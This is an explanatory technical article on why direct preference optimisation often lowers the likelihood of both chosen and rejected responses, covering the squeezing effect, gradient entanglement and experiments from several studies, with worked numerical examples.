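# The squeezing effect in direct preference optimisation and the role of the reward margin

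## What DPO optimises and what it leaves open

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, the answer that a person or another model preferred (the chosen response) and the other answer (the rejected response). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to such comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-reward answers. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function on a fixed set of pairs.

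In many runs, DPO makes both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely, although one would expect the chosen ones to become more likely. The probability of the rejected responses falls further, so the loss improves and the training curves look normal. The lost probability goes to answers outside the training pairs.

### Responses, probabilities and the reference model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so any increase in one token's probability reduces the total probability of the other tokens by the same amount.

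The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is usually extremely small, so practitioners work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of about 0.37, the response has a log-probability of about −100. A drop of 1 in log-probability makes a response about 2.7 times less likely.

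Before DPO, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the likelihood of given responses. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference model, against which DPO measures changes in likelihood. Some teams run SFT on the chosen responses in the preference dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend when the model that generated the pairs is not available.

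The responses in a preference pair can be on-policy or off-policy. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, and people or another model then compare them. Off-policy responses come from people or other models, often through a public dataset. The model being trained may assign a low probability to both responses in an off-policy pair from the start.

### Use in 2026

DPO has lost its place in the best-documented frontier recipes, though it remains common elsewhere. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), the open recipes of 2024 ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The 2026 open models in the survey, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, rely on large-scale reinforcement learning. Several also use on-policy distillation, in which a general model learns from specialist teachers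 on text it has generated itself. In the Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that DPO "starts to disappear" from the leading recipes with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Closed developers publish little about their methods, so this evidence is mostly about open models.

Simpler pipelines still use DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reasoning model whose training includes a DPO stage on pairs with a deliberately large gap in quality. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses part of that pipeline and ends its post-training with DPO. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Lambert cites NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, which both used a form of DPO in late 2025, and judges that the method can produce a solid model but not the best one. *Visual Generation in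 the New Era* (2026) reviewed ten leading technical reports on image generation and found that they had settled on DPO together with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, for the final training stage.

### From a reward to a loss

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF. Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, π_θ the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The aim is to maximise

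E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where E is an average over prompts and over responses sampled from π_θ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is the average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β (beta) sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

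log [π_θ(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The denominator does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one. The objective is then a KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on the model, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum only where the two distributions coincide. The optimal model is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

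The optimal policy under DPO's KL-regularised objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its reward. With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times what it was under the reference model.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues get round it by solving the equation for the reward:

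r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward, which is β times the response's change in log-probability since the reference model. Any model in training has an implicit reward for any response, with no reward model involved. To connect it to the data, they use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. Under that model, a judge prefers y_w (the chosen response) to y_l (the rejected one) with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs in both rewards and cancels. Taking the negative logarithm of the preference probability gives the DPO loss for one pair:

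L = −log σ(βΔ), with

Δ = [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

The log-ratio gap Δ is the chosen response's change in log-probability minus the rejected response's change. The reward margin, m = βΔ, is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. A gap of 14 gives a reward margin of 1.4 at β = 0.1 and 0.14 at β = 0.01. The loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, so calculating Δ from a loss value requires knowing β.

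Papers use "margin" for different quantities. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) uses it for Δ. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the difference between the two current log-probabilities, without a reference model. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) uses it for the sigmoid value σ(m), which lies between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.8 in that paper corresponds to a reward margin of about 1.4.

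Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss. The reference model is frozen and drops out, which leaves

∇L = −βσ(−m) · [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

The factor βσ(−m) is the update weight. When training starts from the reference model, m is zero and the weight is β/2. The weight rises towards β for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly, and shrinks towards zero as m grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

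Taken alone, one term of the DPO gradient raises the likelihood of the chosen response, and the other lowers the likelihood of the rejected one. A training step applies both terms at once, with equal weight, to the same parameters, so the net change in the chosen response's likelihood depends on both.

### What the loss leaves free

Take a pair with β = 0.1 whose chosen response starts at a log-probability of −100 and whose rejected response starts at −105. Three different outcomes of training earn exactly the same loss:

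| | Start | Both fall | They separate | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | −100 | −112 | −93 | −80 |
| Rejected log-probability | −105 | −131 | −112 | −99 |
| Log-ratio gap Δ | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Reward margin m | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Update weight | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The chosen response has become about 160,000 times less likely in the first outcome and about 1,100 times more likely in the second, yet the loss and the update weight are the same in both. The change in the first outcome is small per token. If the chosen response has 100 tokens, their typical probability has fallen from 0.37 to 0.33. But these small decreases at every position leave more probability for other continuations.

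Yuan and colleagues call this under-specification, and they worry about the third outcome as well as the first. A developer who trains a model to stop giving unsafe answers wants the rejected responses to become rarer, but a growing gap does not guarantee that. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. Δ then grows without limit, so training can reduce the loss whatever probability the chosen response has.

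This gap comes from the data rather than the derivation. If the data contained reliable comparisons among all possible responses to a prompt, the differences in implicit reward would determine every probability, since probabilities must sum to one. A real dataset typically has one pair per prompt, which constrains one difference and leaves unconstrained the enormous number of other responses that share the remaining probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two models can therefore improve equally on the preference objective while redistributing probability in substantially different ways.

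The loss does not require the chosen response to become more likely than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −110 and the rejected one −100, and training moves them to −105 and −101. Δ is 6 and the loss has fallen to 0.437, but the rejected response is still about 55 times more likely under the trained model. Cho makes this point in *Continued musing on DPO* with a simplified loss that stops at zero once the new model's gap matches the reference model's. DPO's own loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so enough training may well make the chosen response more likely, but a falling loss does not show that this has happened.

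### The joint fall and its three names

Several groups reported in 2024 that real training runs often follow the first course in the table. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues saw the log-probability of chosen responses fall on datasets where the two responses differ by only a few edits. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both fell while the difference between them grew.

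They argued that we should expect the implicit reward of the chosen responses to fall. The implicit reward, averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the two models differ. If SFT has taught the reference model to reproduce the chosen responses, their average implicit reward has to go down.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, doubted that this fully explains the fall. The argument assumes that the reference model exactly matches the distribution of chosen responses, but the fall also happens in ordinary pipelines, where this assumption doesn't hold. In their own runs, the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both fell with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm dataset. With the larger Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback,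 where the paired answers come from models of different ability, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The joint fall is therefore common in DPO but not inevitable, and it seems to depend on both the data and the model.

Discussions of the fall now use three terms with different meanings. One of them, likelihood displacement, describes the observation without specifying its cause. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses over a training run that reduced the preference loss. The paper also applies the term to any single pair whose chosen response is less likely after training than before.

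The squeezing effect, a term from Ren and Sutherland, is caused by the softmax. When training lowers the probability of one output, that probability moves mainly to whichever other output was already most likely. This happens even without a chosen response or a language model, as in logistic regression with several classes.

Yuan and colleagues use the term "gradient entanglement" to mean that the change in each response's probability depends on the other response's gradient. This causes problems only when, roughly, the two gradients overlap strongly relative to their sizes. Both probabilities then move in the same direction, either up or down.

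Someone auditing a run needs different evidence for displacement, squeezing and entanglement. They can establish displacement from the log-probabilities of the chosen responses before and after training alone. To show squeezing, they also need to find which other outputs gained probability. Testing for entanglement requires the gradients.

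## Tracing where the probability goes when a rejected response is pushed down

Ren and Sutherland analysed a single softmax over a fixed list of labels to work out which outputs gain probability. They then tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response during DPO runs on real language models.

### Pushing down one label

The single-softmax case is multiclass logistic regression. The model multiplies each input's feature vector, a list of numbers that stays fixed during training, by a matrix of trainable weights to get one logit per label. The last layer of a language model works the same way at each position in a text. The labels are tokens, and the rest of the network computes the feature vector (the hidden embedding) from the preceding text.

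Suppose a gradient step lowers the log-probability of one label, y, whose current probability is p_y. The logarithm of p_y equals y's own logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so it depends on every logit, and the step changes all of them:

logit of y: falls by s · (1 − p_y)

logit of any other label i: rises by s · p_i

The effective step size s is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. DPO also multiplies this product by the update weight βσ(−m).

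The other logits rise in proportion to their labels' current probabilities. Ren (2025) explains this intuitively in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that revisits this analysis. One way to make y less likely is to enlarge the softmax denominator, and raising the largest logit enlarges it most because the exponential function is steepest there.

A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, since the other logits have moved too. The new probability of label i is

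p_i · e^(change in logit i) / S,

where S is the average of e^(change in logit) over all labels, weighted by their current probabilities. A label gains only if its own factor exceeds this average.

A step of any size lowers the probability of y, because y's logit is the only one that falls. It also raises the probability of the most likely label other than y, because that label's logit rises the most. If y was the most likely label, the second most likely label gains. Ren and Sutherland prove both results from the ratio of each label's new probability to its old one.

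They also describe some trends that usually hold but that they do not prove in general. Likely labels tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose. The more peaked the distribution, the fewer labels gain, until only the likeliest one does. The effect is also stronger when y was already improbable. A small-step approximation shows why. Label i gains roughly when

p_i > (sum of all squared probabilities) − p_y.

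The sum of squares is close to one for a very peaked distribution and close to zero for a flat one over many labels. The threshold for the other labels is therefore high when the distribution is peaked, and a small p_y lowers it only slightly.

### A worked example

This example uses four tokens, A to D, with probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and an effective step size of 1, which is large enough to make the changes visible. The table shows what happens when training pushes down D, when it pushes down A, and when it pushes down D after all four tokens start out equally likely.

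| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked start | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.957 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.886 | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| Flat start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After pushing down D | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.297 | 0.109 |

Pushing down D from the peaked starting distribution raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03, and lowers D's by 0.99. Before normalisation, this multiplies their probabilities by 2.46, 1.06, 1.03 and 0.37. The weighted average of these factors is 2.31, and only A's factor is above it, so only A gains probability. B and C each lose more than half of theirs, even though their logits rose. D started with a probability of only 0.01, so about 85% of A's gain comes from B and C.

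Pushing down A has a much milder effect. A's logit falls by 0.10 because its probability was already 0.90. The weighted average of the factors is 0.92, and the other three tokens all have factors above one, so they all gain probability. B gets about two thirds of what A loses.

From the flat start, the other three tokens gain equally. But language models rarely have flat distributions. After most contexts, a few tokens hold nearly all the probability and tens of thousands share the rest.

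Ren and Sutherland simulated the same contrasts with 50 labels, five features and a learning rate of 0.5. When every label started with a probability near 0.02, pushing down label 42 spread its probability evenly over the others. They then started from a peaked distribution in which labels 5 to 11 were likely. Pushing down label 11, the most likely, mainly raised labels 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down label 42, whose probability was now about 0.00001, raised label 11 and lowered everything else, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 labels, perhaps because the effective step size was larger.

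They compare pushing down label 11 to on-policy DPO, and pushing down label 42 to off-policy DPO with a rejected response to which the model already assigns low probability.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) reproduced the simulation in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a three-class model on class 0 for ten epochs to imitate SFT, then pushed down class 1. The probabilities of classes 1 and 2 both fell, and only that of class 0 rose. They also attribute this to the push growing fastest along directions in which the loss curves steeply. *Gradient-Gated DPO* also reports that pushing down a class in the tail causes extreme squeezing, and that the update then has almost no further effect.

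DPO is especially prone to this problem because its loss contains log-probabilities. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) presents a similar derivation for reinforcement learning, but differentiates the token's probability instead of its logarithm. The rise in each alternative's logit is then multiplied by the probability of the token that training is pushing down, so the push fades as that token becomes rare. The log-probability gradient in DPO lacks this factor, so a token with a probability of 0.00001 gets a slightly stronger push than one with a probability of 0.1.

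### Adding the pull on the chosen token

The analysis so far leaves out half of the DPO gradient. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens that follow the same prompt. Raising the chosen token's log-probability lowers every other logit in proportion to its current probability, which is the exact opposite of what the push on the rejected token does. With equal step sizes, these two softmax terms cancel. The remaining changes are simple:

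logit of the chosen token: rises by s

logit of the rejected token: falls by s

all other logits: stay the same

With fixed features, the chosen token must therefore gain probability. In the peaked example, let C be the chosen token and D the rejected one. The probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.861, 0.057, 0.078 and 0.004. C rises from 0.03 to 0.078, whereas pushing down D alone would have reduced it to 0.013. The dominant token, A, now loses probability.

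Razin and colleagues prove that the probability of the chosen response can never fall in this setting, and conclude that the squeezing effect does not fully explain likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation in an appendix. They argue that squeezing still dominates when the chosen and rejected tokens follow dissimilar contexts, but leave to future work how the upward pull on the chosen response interacts with the downward push on the rejected one.

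In real models, the chosen token's probability can fall even when the context is the same. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, using prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement and single-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. Much of the probability went to near-duplicates such as lower-case "yes" or "Yes" with a leading space, which are separate tokens.

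Squeezing with fixed features cannot produce this result, because the softmax terms cancel. But training a real network also changes the feature vector. Razin and colleagues call a token's row in the last layer's weight matrix its unembedding. A DPO step moves the feature vector in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in a similar direction. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and a third token may gain more than the chosen one.

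In a fixed-feature model, squeezing can lower the chosen response's probability only if the push comes from a different context. This is usually the case in DPO, because once two responses to the same prompt diverge, their later tokens follow different text.

### How an update in one context affects another

Ren and Sutherland describe the influence of one context on another by splitting an update into three factors. Let u be the context on which the model trains and o the context in which someone observes its predictions. For a small learning rate η,

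change in log-probabilities at o ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u).

G(u) is the residual, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at u. In SFT, it equals the model's predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one for the target token and zeros elsewhere. It sets the direction and strength of the update.

K(o, u) is the similarity kernel, also called the empirical neural tangent kernel. It multiplies the gradients of the logits at o by those at u. This measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits at u also moves those at o. For example, training a digit classifier on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to label some images of a 9 as 4, because the network treats the two shapes as similar.

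The softmax term A(o) converts changes in the logits at o into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities.

The DPO update has two contributions with opposite signs, one from the chosen response and one from the rejected response. Each is a sum over the tokens of that response, and the update weight scales both. In SFT, the residual shrinks as the model learns its target, but in DPO the rejected response's residual grows as that response becomes less likely, so only the update weight limits how strongly DPO pushes the response down.

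With fixed features, the kernel reduces to the dot product of the two feature vectors. This is enough to show how squeezing can lower a chosen token. Suppose the rejected response contains token D in a context where the four tokens have the probabilities of the peaked example. At the corresponding point in the chosen response, the context is different and the chosen token is B, which the model already favours. Let both feature vectors have length one and a dot product of 0.5, so that half of the push carries over. With a step size of 1, the probabilities in the chosen context change as follows:

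| | A | B (chosen) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After the pull on B alone | 0.068 | 0.914 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| After the pull and the push | 0.100 | 0.886 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

The pull on the chosen token, B, is weak because B already has a probability of 0.90, so its logit rises by only 0.10. The push on D raises A's logit by 0.90 in the rejected context, and half of that increase carries over to the chosen context. A's probability there rises and B's falls, even though the features stayed fixed and the update included a pull on B. If B had started at 0.30 and A at 0.68, the pull would have been much stronger and the same update would have raised B to about 0.53. This kind of squeezing is therefore most likely to affect chosen tokens that the model has already learned well.

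The decomposition describes a single step. To explain a whole run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. This is weaker than assuming a constant kernel, as many theoretical analyses do. They tested their assumption on a small digit classifier by calculating the kernel for 200 images at every epoch. The kernel's size changed considerably, but after about 30 epochs the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable.

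Calculating the kernel for a language model would take too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, based on the observed changes in log-probability. The bound was relatively stable in both SFT and DPO. This is weaker evidence that the kernel is stable than a direct measurement would be, since the kernel could change while the bound stays the same. The result supports using the decomposition to predict which responses move up or down together, but probably not to predict how much they move.

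### From single tokens to many pairs

Ren's thesis explains why the pull does not cancel the squeeze in practice, using a chosen response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". At the first token, both the context and the token are the same, so the two gradients cancel completely. At the second, the context is still the same but the tokens differ, so the softmax terms cancel, leaving a direct upward pull on the chosen token. From the third token on, the contexts differ. The cancellation weakens as they diverge further, and squeezing can accumulate over the rest of the sequence.

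Ren tested whether this happens with paired updates, using a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and fixed random features. The chosen and rejected sequences were random and equally long. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the predicted distributions flatter. When Ren also pushed down the rejected sequences with equal strength, the distributions became more peaked, although the token at the peak sometimes changed during training.

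Ren's explanation is that pulls act locally and pushes act globally. Many continuations of a text are acceptable, so pulls from different examples land on different tokens and spread the probability. Pushes can also land on different tokens, but each one moves probability to the token that is already most likely, so their effects add up. The experiment shows that pairing does not prevent squeezing when contexts differ. But its random sequences have none of the structure of real preference data, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in a language model.

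The thesis applies the same reasoning to a full dataset. During an epoch, a chosen response's probability is affected by the upward pull from its own training, the downward push on the rejected response to the same prompt, and the combined pushes on the rejected responses to all the other prompts. Each push on another prompt's rejected response has little effect, but a dataset contains thousands of them. Ren argues that together they eventually outweigh the upward pull, especially late in training, when the rejected responses have become very unlikely.

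This account is plausible but incomplete. Ren does not compare training with and without the other pairs' rejected responses, which would measure how much they contribute, and the single-prompt experiments by Razin and colleagues show that a chosen response's probability can fall without them. Neither the original paper nor the thesis gives a rule for when the push outweighs the pull over a whole response. Ren and Sutherland say that their conclusions mostly agree with those of Razin and colleagues, and that the remaining difference over squeezing needs a more detailed analysis.

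### Following responses through DPO

In their main experiment, Ren and Sutherland measured how the probability of many kinds of text changed during training. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion. Each run used 5,000 training pairs from either Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels, or UltraFeedback.

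For 500 of the training prompts, they built a set of probe responses and recorded the average log-probability of each type as training went on. Besides the chosen and rejected responses, the probes included:

- paraphrases of both by ChatGPT, some of which kept the meaning and changed the wording, while others kept the format and changed the meaning;
- chosen responses to other prompts, from both the training set and the test set;
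- random English sentences, and the words of the chosen response in random order.

The paraphrases show whether training on one response affects similar ones. The shuffled text is a control, since it doesn't closely resemble either response and nobody would want the model to produce it.

The relative rates at which the probabilities fell matched the decomposition. The rejected response's probability fell faster than that of its paraphrases, because the downward push acts on it directly. The chosen response's probability fell more slowly than that of its paraphrases, which get only part of the upward push. Paraphrases of the chosen response also lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, although the model trained on neither.

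Every type of response the researchers tracked ended up less likely, although on several models the chosen response first became more likely. If pushing down the rejected response affected only similar text, it would be hard to explain why unrelated and shuffled text became less likely so quickly. When the researchers ran SFT and then DPO with the same learning rate, the probability of these controls fell much faster once DPO began.

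They then checked whether the missing probability had gone to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the chosen response, they took the log-probability of the most likely token and summed these values. This greedy-token likelihood rose from −113 to −63 over 8 epochs of DPO. For comparison, the log-probability of the chosen response rose from −130 to −90 during SFT, which trains the model to increase it directly.

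The authors also averaged the change in log-probability over the whole vocabulary at every position, which gives a rare token as much weight as a common one. Under DPO, this average fell for every type of response except the chosen one. This is the expected pattern if a few tokens gain probability and nearly all the others lose it. The total probability left for tokens other than the top one shrank faster in DPO than in SFT, but the values became too small for the computer to represent, so the authors had to extrapolate part of the curve.

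On Anthropic-HH, the probabilities of all the tracked responses fell faster during DPO when the preceding SFT stage was longer. The comparison covered zero, one and ten epochs of SFT on the chosen responses, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in both stages. The proposed explanation is that SFT makes the distributions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely, both of which strengthen squeezing.

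The experiment changes both properties at once, so it cannot show which matters more. The faster fall of the chosen response does not by itself favour squeezing over the argument by Rafailov and colleagues that a reference model trained on the chosen responses leaves them little room to rise. The faster fall of the controls is better evidence for squeezing, because that argument does not cover shuffled text.

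Two later studies found a similar pattern. In one of them, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on programming tasks with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on 2,500 examples and used 500 of them as probes. Under DPO, all the tracked responses became less likely, while the top tokens became more likely. The probes for one task included programs more efficient than the chosen ones, and these also became less likely. Running SFT first did not stop the chosen response's probability from falling.

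Luo and colleagues tracked the probabilities of chosen responses, rejected responses and the responses the model was most confident in. They used GPT-2 on comparisons of answers to questions, and Pythia 2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. Under ordinary training, the probability of the responses the model was most confident in rose, and a modified optimiser prevented this.

These results make it likely that DPO concentrates probability on the model's top tokens across a range of small models and datasets. They are weaker evidence that squeezing is the cause, because a change in the features could also make the distributions more peaked, and log-probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Ren and Sutherland tested this more directly by running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, which made the rejected responses more likely at the start. The likelihood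 of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO and the greedy-token likelihood ended lower, as expected under squeezing.

### What greedy-token likelihood measures

The name can suggest that the measure is the likelihood of the answer that the model would give under greedy decoding, where it always generates its most likely next token. The two are different. Greedy decoding adds each top token to the text and continues from there. Greedy-token likelihood always continues from the given response:

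sum over positions k of max over tokens v of log π_θ(v | x, y_w up to position k − 1).

Suppose the chosen response begins "I think so". After "I", the model's most likely next token might be "am". The measure adds the log-probability of "am", discards the token, and moves on to the context "I think". The most likely token there might be "that", which fits after "I think" but not after "I am". Ren warns in the thesis that the sequence of these tokens is not necessarily fluent or grammatical.

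A rise in the measure means that the model's next-token distributions have become more concentrated along the chosen text. For a response of 100 tokens, a rise from −113 to −63 means that the typical probability of the top token went from 0.32 to 0.53. Because the top token at a position can change during training, a rise does not mean that any particular sequence became more likely.

Greedy-token likelihood is never lower than the log-probability of the same response, because the top token at each position is at least as likely as the actual one. When both rise, the model may just be learning the response. When the chosen response's log-probability falls and the greedy-token likelihood rises, the model is becoming more confident in tokens that differ from the chosen ones at some positions. An auditor can calculate both from a single pass through the model, which already produces the logits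 for the whole vocabulary, and can record which tokens are gaining probability at each position.

When Ren repeated the measurement along random sequences of words instead of the chosen text, the likelihood of the top tokens rose as well. Neither measurement covers text the model generates itself, where an early token changes the context for everything after it. Finding out which complete answers have become more likely requires sampling responses before and after DPO and scoring both sets under both models.

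## Predicting which preference pairs lower the chosen response

Squeezing explains where probability tends to go, but it only roughly predicts which training pairs will end up with a less likely chosen response. Two groups looked for properties of a pair that could be checked before or during training. Yuan and colleagues compare the gradients of the two responses, and Razin and colleagues compare the model's internal representations of them.

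### The gradient condition

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected response's log-probability with respect to all the parameters in training. A step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss for one pair moves the parameters by

C · (g_w − g_l),

where C is the learning rate times the update weight βσ(−m), and so is always positive. If the step is small, a response's log-probability changes by roughly the inner product (dot product) of its own gradient with this movement. Yuan and colleagues therefore get

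change in chosen log-probability ≈ C · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C · (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²).

The squared length ‖g_w‖² measures how much training on the chosen response raises its probability. The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ measures how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The chosen response becomes less likely when the inner product is larger than the squared length.

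Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the log-ratio gap Δ grows by C‖g_w − g_l‖², which cannot be negative. The chosen response therefore cannot fall while the rejected one rises, which leaves three outcomes:

| | They separate | Both fall | Both rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Below both squared lengths | Above ‖g_w‖², below ‖g_l‖² | Above ‖g_l‖², below ‖g_w‖² |
| Example: ‖g_w‖², ‖g_l‖² | 4, 9 | 4, 9 | 9, 4 |
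| Example: ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Change in chosen | +C | −C | +4C |
| Change in rejected | −6C | −4C | +C |
| Change in Δ | +7C | +3C | +3C |

The reward margin and beta enter only through C, which scales every change in a column by the same factor. At a given point in training, they affect how much the chosen response's probability falls, but not whether it falls.

Equivalently, the chosen response falls when the cosine similarity of the two gradients exceeds the ratio ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. In the middle column, the cosine is 5/6 (0.83), which exceeds the ratio of 2/3. If the two gradients had the same length, no amount of overlap could lower the chosen response, so a high cosine alone is not a warning sign. If g_l were three times as long as g_w, any cosine above one third would be enough.

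Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the larger gradient. They do not explain why, but the residuals suggest two reasons. A token's log-probability has a larger gradient when the model gives the token a low probability, and a longer response adds more token gradients to the sum. SFT on the chosen responses makes them more likely, which shrinks g_w. DPO then makes the rejected responses less likely, which increases g_l. A pair could therefore move from the first column to the second during training, which would fit the runs in which Ren and Sutherland saw the chosen response's probability rise and then fall.

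To see the effect in practice, Yuan and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used β = 0.1, ran one epoch with no further SFT, and trained small added matrices (LoRA) instead of the full weights. On held-out pairs, DPO tended to lower the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries, with a larger drop for the rejected ones. The two log-probabilities also rose and fell together from step to step.

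Entanglement should produce this pattern, but the runs do not directly test the condition. The curves average over pairs the model did not train on, whereas the condition describes how an update on a pair affects that same pair. The condition also assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient separately, so inner products of the raw gradients are only a guide to the effect of a real step.

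### Why shared tokens matter

A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. The inner product of the chosen and rejected responses' gradients is therefore a sum over every combination of a chosen token and a rejected token, and individual terms can have the opposite sign to the total.

Different tokens in the same context tend to contribute a negative term. Yuan and colleagues prove this for one-token responses when only the last layer is trained and the model assigns equal probability to all M tokens. The inner product is then −‖h‖²/M and both squared lengths are ‖h‖²(M − 1)/M, where h is the fixed hidden embedding. The chosen token's log-probability therefore rises by C‖h‖² for any M, and the rejected token's falls by the same amount.

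The same token in similar contexts usually contributes a large positive term, because raising its probability in one context raises it in the other. Suppose the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one replaces "positive" with "negative". Only that word makes the two responses' gradients less similar, while the matching words after it make them more similar.

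Yuan and colleagues work out the change at each position for pairs like this one, in a simplified model where an update at a position in one response carries over fully to the same position in the other. Their result has three parts:

- Before the differing word, the two responses are identical, so their gradients cancel and nothing changes.
- At the differing word, the chosen token's log-probability rises by an amount proportional to 1 − p_w + p_l, where p_w and p_l are the current probabilities of the two words.
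- After the differing word, the chosen response's tokens become less likely, provided that the model finds each shared token at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one, and every other token no more likely.

Shared tokens can lower the chosen response because training pushes them down in the rejected response more strongly than it pulls them up in the chosen one. Suppose a shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.6 after the rejected word, and one other token has the remaining probability in each case. The pull on the shared token's logit is proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the push to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the logit falls. The token's log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.06 in units of the step size. If the differing words have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the chosen word gains 0.8 in the same units. Fourteen such shared tokens would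 more than cancel that gain and lower the log-probability of the whole response.

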